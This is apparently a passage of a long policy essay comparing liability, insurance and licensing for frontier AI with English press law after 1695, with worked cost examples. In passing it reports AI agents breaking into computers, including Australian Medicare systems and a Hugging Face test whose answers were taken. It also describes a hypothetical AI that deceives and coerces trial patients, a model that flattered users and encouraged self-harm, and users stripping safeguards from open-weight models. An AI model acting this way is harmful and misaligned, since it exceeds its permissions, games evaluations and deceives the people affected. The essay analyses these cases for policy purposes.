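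The threat of charges led to no prosecution. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that nobody expected OpenAI to face consequences for what Albanese called a minor hack. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no court has tested whether current law applied. But the government plainly thought the law too weak, and in November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans compulsory safety standards and a regulator that can test models and penalise companies, and it is considering a new crime of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. The Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they did not know "the computer was loaded".

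By early November, Dickinson Wright knew of two US lawsuits against OpenAI over its agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition. OpenAI is contesting the suit and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

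Uthmeier wants an injunction as well as a finding of liability. Among other things, he has asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails". If the court granted that request, it, rather than a legislature, would impose an approval requirement on one company as the result of a lawsuit about past conduct.

Neither suit came from Hugging Face or anyone else whose computers the agents had entered, perhaps because their losses were small. In July Porcaro described the known loss of data as fairly benign, since it consisted of answers to a test. A hospital that had cancelled three days of surgery would have much more reason to sue. But if victims sue only over serious damage, liability gives developers little reason to worry about near misses, which are often the best warning of a serious accident.

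### Compared with the press after 1695

The Crown could prosecute a pamphlet for its tendency alone, without waiting for serious damage. Applying a law like that to chatbots would be oppressive, and requiring the hospital to prove actual damage is much fairer to the developer. That requirement also means civil liability for AI starts later than punishment did under the law of libel. Criminal penalties for unsafe conduct could start earlier, as Australia's proposed offence might, depending on how parliament writes it.

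When the Crown prosecuted a libel, it had the text and needed to find the people behind it. A break-in can be harder to discover than a pamphlet, because the victim may not know it happened. The Australian government learned of the Medicare intrusion 83 days later, and only because OpenAI told it. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic admitted to the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Both said they would welcome a duty to report them.

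Australia plans to require companies to report break-ins by their own agents, which would help courts find whoever is responsible, as Locke's rule about names on books was meant to do. The duty is more demanding than Locke's rule, under which a printer only had to put his name on a book he might consider lawful. A company would have to report its own agent's intrusion, sometimes to a victim who would never otherwise have found out. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which is sensible because a company that faced the full penalty either way might keep quiet.

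Just as the Crown could choose among author, printer and bookseller, the hospital could choose between the developer and the company that ran the agent. It would probably pursue the developer, which has more money. Ayres and Balkin say that people who use AI agents should answer for them as employers answer for their staff, a principle like the one that convicted John Almon. New Jersey's current product law often lets a shop escape strict liability by identifying the manufacturer, much as Locke would have let a bookseller name his supplier. A5607 does not specify whether a chatbot provider could do the same.

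The English courts were also quicker. Defoe pleaded guilty seven months after publishing *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*, and a jury convicted Almon six months after Junius's letter appeared. *Garcia* settled fifteen months after it was filed, without reaching a jury. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Attorney General could start a case on his own authority and the Crown had little to prove, whereas the grieving mother who brought *Garcia* had to argue that product law applied to a chatbot at all. Later claimants should find that argument easier to make. But a settlement creates no precedent, so if developers keep settling the strongest cases, they may go on releasing models for years before a higher court rules on what reasonable care requires.

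## Does liability deter harm larger than a company can pay for?

Even if courts worked quickly and never made a mistake, they could not take more from a developer than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if he cannot pay the damages a court would award, and the part he cannot pay does not deter him. The usual example is an uninsured driver with no savings. A company with billions in the bank is in the same position if it might cause trillions in harm.

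### Shavell's four considerations

Economists have a standard way of choosing between liability and safety rules. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) considers who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether that party might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. He thought the law already reflected these considerations fairly well, since it leaves ordinary accidents mostly to the courts but directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment.

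Frontier developers know their models better than a regulator does, which favours liability. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it has to set one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the others. A firm that faces liability can fit its precautions to its own risk. However, the law professor Gabriel Weil, interviewed for the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), thought that even the leading laboratories did not really know how to make a model safe.

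This advantage is smaller when firms pose similar risks. It should also be smaller when there are few firms, because officials could study each one, and only a handful of companies make frontier models. Officials may also know things that a developer does not, such as how foreign hackers work. Shavell extends his model to this case and finds that a firm that underestimates a danger takes too little care under liability, and that a safety rule can correct this.

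A developer may escape a lawsuit because nobody discovers the harm, as could have happened with the Medicare intrusion, or because nobody can prove which model was responsible. Someone who used a model to help make a weapon would try to hide having done so, and might have used several models. Economists usually propose multiplying the damages. If victims trace one harm in ten to the developer, and it pays ten times the loss in each traced case, it will on average pay for the losses it causes, provided it can afford the multiplied damages.

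The cost of running each system matters less for frontier models. Liability costs little until someone is hurt, whereas taxpayers fund a regulator even in years when nothing goes wrong. Lawsuits are expensive once they start, and older estimates put the cost of American injury litigation at a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. For everyday harms from software, liability is probably still cheaper, because harmless releases never reach a court. But a testing agency's budget is tiny beside a loss of trillions, and a disaster on that scale would bring courts more claims than they could hear. The delay that approval causes would be a much bigger drawback than the officials' salaries.

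### A worked example

Most of the difficulty comes from the limit on what a developer can pay. In Shavell's model, a firm spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society is best off when *x* + *p(x)h* is as small as possible. But if the firm has assets of *y*, and victims would sue it with probability *q*, it will try to minimise *x* + *p(x)q* min(*h*, *y*), where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. A firm therefore takes the right amount of care only if its victims are certain to sue and it can pay them in full.

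Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets plans to release a model that has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Suppose also that the developer is strictly liable, that victims would certainly sue, and that the developer could halve the risk by spending $1 billion on a precaution.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $10 trillion | $50 billion |
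| Expected loss without the precaution | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $5 billion | $25 million |
| Saving from the precaution | $5 billion | $25 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by five times what it costs, but the developer's by only a fortieth of what it costs, so the developer will not take it. The threat of damages would make the precaution worth buying only if the developer had at least $2 trillion in assets. The developer would also spend no more to prevent this disaster than to prevent one that did $50 billion of harm, because it would lose everything in either case.

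Negligence deters slightly better than strict liability here. If a court accepted that the precaution amounted to reasonable care, a developer that took it would owe nothing even if the disaster happened. The precaution would then save the developer the whole $50 million, which is still only a twentieth of the cost.

The example leaves out other reasons to avoid a disaster. The developer's managers would not want to live through one or be remembered for it, and its owners would lose future profits. These reasons may well matter more than $25 million, but they would exist without liability. Investors may also value a developer at far more than $50 billion, but much of that value depends on future sales and would probably vanish after a disaster, when victims would need it for compensation.

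Shavell concludes that if firms can pay for only a small part of the harm, a safety rule works best, and adding liability makes no difference because no firm does more than the rule requires. If they can pay for more of it, using both is better than using either alone. But he assumes the regulator knows the average risk and can set the best standard for it. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a frontier model will cause a disaster, so a regulator could also get the standard badly wrong.

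### Making small accidents pay for large ones

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making a developer pay for the disaster it risked as well as the harm it caused, so that liability might deter harm larger than a company can pay for. Courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a model did limited harm in a way that suggested it could have done far more.

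He gave AXRP the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred fall ill. They can sue for their injuries in the ordinary way. But when the developer released the system, it could not have been sure that a program that would deceive people would cause no greater harm than this. The jury would estimate how likely a much worse outcome should have seemed at release, multiply that probability by the harm the outcome would have caused, and add a share of the result to the award.

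In the worked example, the expected harm is $10 billion and the developer expects to pay $50 million, which leaves $9.95 billion uncovered. Suppose the same release also has a 50 percent chance of causing a small accident that leads to a lawsuit. A court would divide the $9.95 billion by 50 percent and award punitive damages of $19.9 billion, which the developer could pay. Halving the risk of disaster would now save the developer about $5 billion, as long as juries recognised that the risk had fallen, so it would buy the precaution.

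Now suppose that the chance of a small accident is only 2 percent. The award would have to be $497.5 billion, about ten times what the developer owns. The developer would lose at most $50 billion, so its expected cost is $1 billion. A precaution that halved the risk of both the accident and the disaster would save it roughly $500 million, half of what the precaution costs, so the developer would again do nothing. It can pay the full award only if the chance of a small accident is about 20 percent or more. Weil's remedy therefore works when a danger usually gives some warning, but not when it seldom does.

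The remedy also assumes that small and large harms have the same causes, so that a developer has to make its model safer in general to avoid punitive damages. If the causes differ, the developer can prevent the small accidents without reducing the chance of disaster. In an online discussion, Weil accepted that developers might eliminate the warning signs "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk". He proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one.

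The break-ins of 2026 look like the kind of accident Weil has in mind. Better barriers around a test would probably help stop both an agent that steals the answers and one that shuts down a power grid. Punitive damages would also give victims with small losses a reason to sue, which Hugging Face does not seem to have had. A model that could help someone make a new pathogen is a harder case, because it might cause no harm until someone used it for that. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, worried about models capable enough to do serious harm without leaving a trace. Weil replied that some would fail in the attempt or would not care about being caught, but he agreed that governments would need other tools for dangers that give no warning.

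Juries would have to estimate a risk that experts disagree about enormously. Weil thinks this is tolerable because developers respond to what they expect to pay, so juries' mistakes do little damage if their estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. That is reasonable for car accidents because there are many of them. With only a few AI cases, developers could have to base their expectations mostly on a single wild verdict. The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula that would increase damages according to how many dangerous features from a checklist were present in a case. Weil thought the formula was arbitrary and hard to apply to features that a model has only partly.

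American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed the victim's loss. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the loss would be acceptable. An award of $19.9 billion to a hospital that had lost $2 million would be almost ten thousand times the loss. Weil did not expect judges to make these changes on their own. He thought a state legislature could remove the need to prove recklessness, and a statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving developers fair warning.

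Despite these obstacles, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) rejects three other writers' view that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil's proposal now relies on more than damages. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk he planned to give that February lists strict liability, punitive damages, and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

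### Could developers insure against disaster?

A developer has little reason to buy this much insurance voluntarily, so the law would have to require it. At a fair price, a policy covering the whole $10 trillion in the worked example would cost $10 billion, and nearly all of that would pay for losses beyond what the developer could pay itself.

Under Weil's version, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the required amount of insurance accordingly. The developer could release the model if an insurer would sell it the policy at a price it could afford. Weil trusts this more than an official's decision to allow or refuse a release. It would also help with developers who sincerely but wrongly believe their models are safe, because they would have to convince an insurer with its own money at stake. An insurer that refused would in practice stop the release, as a nervous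 bookseller could stop a book under Locke's scheme.

The main weakness is the amount of cover available. Weil understood in 2024 that insurance policies tended to top out at about $10 billion, which is less than the developer in the example already owns. In his paper he had assumed that cover might reach $1 trillion, but he told AXRP that courts should start with a low limit and raise it if a developer proved that it could buy more. Even if an insurer sold a policy covering $100 billion, the fair price would be $100 million, and the precaution would reduce it by $50 million, far less than $1 billion.

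An insurer can do more good by inspecting the developer and refusing to cover it unless it takes the precaution. If the insurer cannot judge how careful a developer is, compulsory insurance may make things worse, because careful and careless developers will pay the same premium and neither will fear losing its own money.

Insurers have been cautious about AI. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. The next month the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

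Businesses can still buy some cover. The reinsurer Munich Re has for years sold policies that pay if an AI system performs worse than promised, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering similar ones through the Lloyd's market in London. These policies are useful to a shop whose chatbot misquotes its prices, but far too small for a frontier developer facing a disaster. Insurers also have reason to avoid covering frontier developers, because thousands of companies may rely on the same model and one fault could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

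### The nuclear scheme

The United States has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private cover for each site. In 2024, regulators raised this amount from $450 million. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they run, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. The country has roughly 95 such reactors, so about $16 billion is available. The operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to consider what to do about any remaining losses, and in 2024 it extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

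The scheme has worked well for the accidents that have happened. Insurers paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the operators have never had to contribute to the shared layer. Each operator would have to help pay for the others' accidents, so each has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. Frontier developers might find a similar arrangement uncomfortable, but it is partly meant to put that pressure on them.

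But Congress passed the Act to limit what companies could owe, because they were reluctant to build reactors while a single accident could ruin them. Sixteen billion dollars is far less than the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which the Japanese government has put at well over $100 billion, and it would cover less than 0.2 percent of the harm in the worked example. A pool of AI developers would also have far fewer members than there are reactors. And Price-Anderson is not the only safeguard, since an operator needs a federal licence to run a reactor.

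### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

A developer can run short of money long before it causes a disaster. Character Technologies, the defendant in *Garcia*, was valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and estimated both its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million.

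Lawsuits were only part of Character.ai's trouble. In CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, the chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Computing power and skilled staff cost more than the company earned. Settling *Garcia* and several other families' claims had not ended the litigation. Kentucky had sued in January over harm to children, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist.

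Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against a company. People with injury claims are then usually paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and share whatever is left with other creditors. Character Technologies told the court that it hoped to settle all the private and government claims together. According to the court's notice, reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. A buyer could then run the chatbots without paying for harm they had caused under the previous owner, and the claimants would have to seek payment from the proceeds of the sale.

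Character.ai's two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the lowest estimate of what the company owed, though it may have had other assets. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* names the winning bidder for the app as Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund. Disney was to pay another $20 million for a licence to the technology. According to Character.ai's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Disney would also get some of the legal claims that Character.ai held.

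Neither sale was final in early December. Geoghegan (2026) reports in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* that state attorneys general asked the judge to postpone the 7 December hearing by a week. The company declined to discuss how the bankruptcy might affect the claims against it, and it is still unknown how much the claimants will receive.

Much of the company's value had already gone elsewhere. Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders in 2024. By the time of the bankruptcy, 66 of its 86 employees had moved to Disney, which was expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report that draws on Reuters. That is about four times what the two sales would raise. Representatives of 41 states complained that the hiring had disadvantaged other bidders. The judge let the sale process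 continue but postponed a decision on terms that would have released Disney and the former employees from legal claims.

In Shavell's model, a firm's assets stay in place until the victims sue. But an AI company's most valuable asset may be its engineers, and no court can make them stay and work for the creditors. If another company hires them, even for good reasons, less is left for claimants. Victims are better off if they can also sue a richer company that helped build the product, as the families did when they sued Google.

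### The printer who could not pay

Many London printers in the eighteenth century were judgment-proof too, in that they could not have paid for the harm caused by a riot or a rebellion. This did not trouble the Crown much, because it did not depend on their money. It could punish printers with the pillory or gaol. It also used sureties, which gave friends who had pledged money for a printer a reason to watch him, as a good insurer would watch an AI developer.

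Courts can imprison the people who run a company. Managers who would not spend $1 billion to save their company $25 million might do so to stay out of prison. Senator Murphy was relying on this when he warned the heads of AI companies that they might be imprisoned. Unlike the threat of damages, the threat of prison does not weaken when the company has no money. But it also has an upper limit, because a manager who risks $10 trillion of harm cannot serve a much longer sentence than one who risks $50 billion. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the manager personally broke the law, which would be difficult if no law required the precaution. The Crown convicted John Almon over a sale he said he knew nothing about, but few people would want to imprison an executive on that basis.

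## Does punishment afterwards fail when the harm cannot be undone?

Prison cannot undo a murder, but the threat of it protects people by giving others a reason not to kill. So the fact that a harm is irreversible does not by itself show that punishment comes too late. The law professor Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time moves forward. He separates two ideas that people confuse when they use the word. One is that some losses are unique, so nothing could make up for them. The other is that some steps close off later choices, which can make it worth paying to delay them.

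The size of a harm matters separately from whether it can be undone. The law can rely on punishing murderers partly because society survives each murder. England and Wales still have about five hundred homicides a year, and people regard that as a failure of the law but not a reason to abandon it. A law that only made world-ending disasters less frequent would be much less useful, because society would not survive the first one.

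The objection to relying on punishment therefore needs more than irreversible harm. It succeeds if the disaster would leave no court to award damages or nobody to pay them, because the threat is then empty. It is also strong if nobody can withdraw the dangerous product once it is released, or if no smaller failure comes first as a warning. Liability usually makes products safer through a series of accidents, as victims sue, makers fix the faults, and competitors' lawyers take notice. Without warnings or the chance to withdraw the product, safety depends on how much the maker feared the law before the first accident.

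### The case for requiring permission

An October 2026 essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that liability fails when the harm cannot be undone. Its writer wanted Congress to postpone Anthropic's sale of shares to the public until Congress had set up a licensing system for frontier models. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The essay argues that the state grants this privilege on the understanding that somebody will pay for the harm a company does. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims of a chemical plant explosion, but on this argument nothing can pay for a catastrophe that threatens humanity, so "the only instrument that works is regulation before the fact".

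Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, which is less than 1 percent of a $10 trillion loss.

The essay is right about compensation, but liability is also meant to deter. Its writer also suggests making executives personally liable, in civil and criminal law, for a catastrophic failure. That could help only if executives feared it beforehand, so the writer does not really believe that advance regulation is the only tool that works.

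*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on states' duty to regulate AI, accepts that holding designers responsible may be moot if a superintelligent system ends humanity. For attacks that fall short of this, it argues, states would have to investigate and prosecute the people responsible. This seems right, and it leaves a lot of room for punishment, because courts can survive very large disasters. The Covid-19 pandemic cost the world economy well over $10 trillion by most estimates, and courts went on sitting, often by video. After a disaster of that size, a developer could not pay for the damage, but its managers could still go to prison.

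Weil, the most prominent advocate of liability for AI, concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the punitive damages he proposes would not work against a disaster that gives no warning. He also notes that a developer might publish details of its model that help slower laboratories catch up, and that the leading laboratories might then rush and take less care. A court could not sensibly hold that developer liable for harm later caused by a rival's rushed model.

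*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) quotes Matthew Scherer's point that it is hard to limit the harm an AI system does once someone has developed it, but that this does not make it harder to regulate development in advance. That is a good reason to act early, provided regulators know at that stage what to look for.

### A release that nobody can recall

Open-weight models come closest to being products that nobody can withdraw. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on computers it controlled. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. People download OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If somebody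 found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a better version, but it could not make people delete their copies of the old one.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Z.AI releases open-weight models itself, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

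Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The filter that helped Anthropic get Fable back on sale in July 2026 would have been little use on an open-weight model, because anyone running it could have left the filter out. Casper and colleagues say that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A more durable precaution is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Some experiments have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons this way, though one attempt with gpt-oss did not work. The method may work less well against hacking, since defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. The developer has to take this precaution before release, and a lawsuit afterwards cannot add it to the copies already in use.

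Sunstein's idea about lost choices is most useful here. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes a principle of giving something up to keep things as they are, which preserves one's options while new information comes in. An official who wrongly refuses an open-weight release can allow it six months later, but he cannot undo a release he wrongly allowed.

Waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Releasing a model in stages, which Casper and colleagues recommend studying further, is one way to learn. The developer first lets people use the model on the developer's computers, watches what they do with it, and then decides whether to publish the weights. This harms the public less than a ban, but hospitals that must keep patients' records on their own machines still have to wait, as do researchers who want to study how the model works inside. A developer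 might release in stages simply because it feared being sued, so the argument supports caution about open weights more directly than it supports a licence.

Refusing one release may also achieve little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes judging an open-weight model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge about biological threats. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that open-weight models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well. If an American official had blocked OpenAI's model, the Chinese models would still have been online, much as the order against *The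 Progressive* left someone unconnected with the magazine free to publish.

Judging models by marginal risk lets small increases add up, as the safety report warns. If officials compare each model only with the last one, they may never find one dangerous enough to refuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) is stricter and argues that nobody should release a model that cannot be released safely. That rule avoids the problem of small increases, but it would block a useful model even when an equally dangerous one was already free to download.

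### L'Estrange's warning

Defenders of press licensing also thought they were preventing a catastrophe. When the royalist pamphleteer Roger L'Estrange published *Considerations and proposals in order to the regulation of the press* in 1663, his readers could remember a civil war that had killed perhaps 200,000 people in England alone. According to its full title, the work included examples of "treasonous, and seditious pamphlets" to prove that regulation was necessary.

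The government could already punish publications before the Licensing Act. Deazley describes a treason statute of 1661 that covered printed as well as spoken words, and Secretaries of State were already issuing warrants over seditious libels. In his account, ministers wanted licensing because these methods either banned particular works or acted only after publication. L'Estrange's tract in effect won him the post of Surveyor of the Press, the official in charge of suppressing unlicensed books. He did not trust printers and booksellers to police their own trade, but Locke's later scheme would have relied on them to do so.

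His argument depends on the press having caused the war, and the dates fit only loosely. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, press controls collapsed, and fighting began in England the next year. But the Scots had taken up arms against Charles I in 1639, when the Star Chamber's decree on printing was still in force in England, and the cost of fighting them forced him to call Parliament. Press controls collapsed largely because the government was already failing, and the uncontrolled press then probably made matters worse. Licensing also didn't prevent the overthrow of James II in 1688, when the Act was fully in force.

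England after 1695 offers an imperfect test of L'Estrange's prediction. In November 1709 Henry Sacheverell, a high-church clergyman, preached in St Paul's Cathedral against Dissenters and the politicians who tolerated them. He had the sermon printed, and it sold tens of thousands of copies. The Whig ministry had the Commons impeach him. During his trial the following March, crowds wrecked several Dissenting meeting houses in London and burned the contents in the streets, until soldiers dispersed the crowds.

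This was the sort of thing L'Estrange had warned about, but the worst rioting came about four months after the sermon, during the trial, so the attempt to punish Sacheverell seems to have provoked it. A licenser might not have stopped the sermon anyway. The Act of 1662 let the Bishop of London license works of divinity, and the bishop at the time of the trial, Henry Compton, voted to acquit Sacheverell.

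The Jacobite risings were much more serious. Supporters of the exiled Stuarts rebelled in 1715 and in 1745, when their army marched as far south as Derby, and several thousand people died. Jacobite pamphlets had circulated, including the one for which John Matthews was hanged, but both rebellions drew most of their strength from Scotland, where England's Licensing Act had not governed the press. Religion, loyalty to the old dynasty and resentment of the union with England explain more of the fighting than London pamphlets do. Jacobites had also fought in Scotland in 1689, six years before licensing ended. Defoe wrote in *An Essay on the Regulation of the Press* (1704) that everyone called the licentiousness of the press a public grievance, but that it was "much easier to say it is so, than to prove it", and the events of the next half-century did not prove it.

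All this is fairly good evidence against L'Estrange's argument, but weak evidence about any other hazard. A seditious pamphlet has to persuade thousands of people, who then need leaders, weapons and somewhere to meet. That takes months, during which ministers can arrest the leaders, move troops and pay somebody to write a reply. Instructions for making a dangerous virus have to reach only one capable person who already wants to use them, and a published reply cannot stop a virus.

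England is also a single case, and people cite it partly because things turned out well. The state grew stronger after 1695 for reasons unconnected with printing, such as a larger army and better credit. If the Jacobites had taken London in 1745, supporters of licensing would probably cite the lapse of the Licensing Act as a warning, on equally weak evidence.

England had survived even the disaster that L'Estrange feared. Deazley mentions that an Act of 1660 confirmed the judgments courts had made since May 1642, so that nobody could overturn them for lack of royal authority. Courts had kept deciding cases through a civil war and the execution of a king. England's experience therefore doesn't show what happens when no court is left.

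### When refusal also kills

Refusing permission can also lead to deaths, as it would have done if officials had held back sulfanilamide tablets in 1937. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein accepts that governments may regulate a danger before they have decisive evidence of it. He objects to a stronger rule that forbids any step that might do serious harm, because a refusal may also do serious harm, so the rule would forbid every option. With AI, a refusal might harm people defending their computers. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run open-weight models on their own machines to find flaws and respond to attacks, without depending on a few companies.

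If an official refuses to license a model that would have saved lives, the resulting deaths cannot be undone either. But he can reverse the refusal and limit further deaths, so wrongly refusing a model is less dangerous than wrongly approving one, unless the refused model would have saved a very large number of people quickly.

Reviewers may also miss the danger. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated assessments cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system, and that lawyers should therefore pay more attention to what happens afterwards. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives some support to this in its review of Anthropic's own assessment of its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less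 confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An official deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

This point is strong for dangers that appear gradually. It is weaker for dangers that give no warning, because in that case several weeks without incident are poor evidence of safety. A review can also be worth having even if it catches only some of the dangerous models.

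The last reply is that the threat of punishment works before the harm, by influencing the decision whether to take the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this even to human extinction. A developer about to release a very advanced system cannot tell how likely its failures are to end humanity rather than leave the courts standing, so a penalty set in advance for releasing an uncertified system discourages both kinds of failure. The paper accepts that after an extinction nobody could collect anything beyond the collateral the developer had already put up. The idea is ingenious, but penalising release without a certificate comes close to requiring a licence.

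A more awkward problem with relying on fear is that the people who run AI companies would die in an extinction along with everyone else, and no court can threaten them with anything worse. According to the Common Dreams essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. That may include outcomes well short of extinction, but his company still builds frontier models. Developers often say that their rivals would go ahead without them. The threat of damages is unlikely to deter many people who already accept such a risk, but a licensing rule could stop them whatever they believed, at least within one country.

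### What a review would be worth

These replies show that both refusing and permitting can do harm, so the choice depends partly on numbers. Suppose that reviewing a model before release costs $2 billion in delay and prevents half of the disasters that would otherwise happen, each of which would cost $10 trillion. The expected benefit of the review is then $5 trillion multiplied by the chance of a disaster without it.

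| Chance of disaster without a review | Value of the review | Value after the $2 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 billion | $48 billion gain |
| 0.1% | $5 billion | $3 billion gain |
| 0.04% | $2 billion | Break-even |
| 0.01% | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion loss |

The table gives the chance of disaster that remains when developers already face liability. If liability makes them more careful, there is less for the review to prevent. The result also depends on how good the reviewers are. If they would prevent only one disaster in ten, the review breaks even at a 0.2 percent chance of disaster instead of 0.04 percent.

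The same calculation shows why irreversibility matters as well as the size of the harm. Suppose two models each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing the disaster. One is closed, and four times out of five its developer would notice early trouble and switch it off in time. That leaves a 0.02 percent chance of disaster, so a review is worth $1 billion, which is less than it costs. The other model is open-weight, and because nobody can switch it off, a review is worth the full $5 billion. On these figures, officials should review the open-weight model and leave the closed one to liability, although both could do the same amount of damage.

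The calculation is little help when the harm is human extinction. If that loss is valued at a thousand times $10 trillion, the review is worthwhile even when the chance of extinction is one in 2.5 million. Nobody could show that a frontier model is safer than that, so the calculation would always favour review. The judge in *The Progressive* case reasoned similarly when he gave the possibility of nuclear war more weight than the doubts about the chain of events that could lead to it.

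For smaller disasters, the answer depends on whether the chance is nearer 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent, and nobody can measure it that precisely. One approach is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists on 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. For 18 kinds, the specialists put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10 percent or more if things went on as they were. With practical precautions, no kind fell to 5 percent or below, and five stayed above 10 percent, including weapons and cyberattacks as well as dangerous capabilities.

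These figures are alarming, but they are hard to use for a decision about one model. They cover all AI together, and the survey's examples of a catastrophe include a loss of more than $100 billion, a hundredth of the loss in the table. A 10 percent risk shared equally would come to about 0.1 percent per release across a hundred releases, or about 0.01 percent across a thousand. With the loss in the table, the review would be worth its cost at 0.1 percent but not at 0.01 percent. For a $100 billion disaster, it would be worth only $50 million even at 0.1 percent.

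Developers tend to describe risk in words rather than numbers. In one risk report Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than" for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had raised its broad estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. An outsider cannot tell whether "very low" or "low" means more or less than 0.04 percent.

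Outside reviewers can at least check a developer's reasoning about risk. Anthropic's report of February 2026 also argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This finding does not mean that the risk was high.

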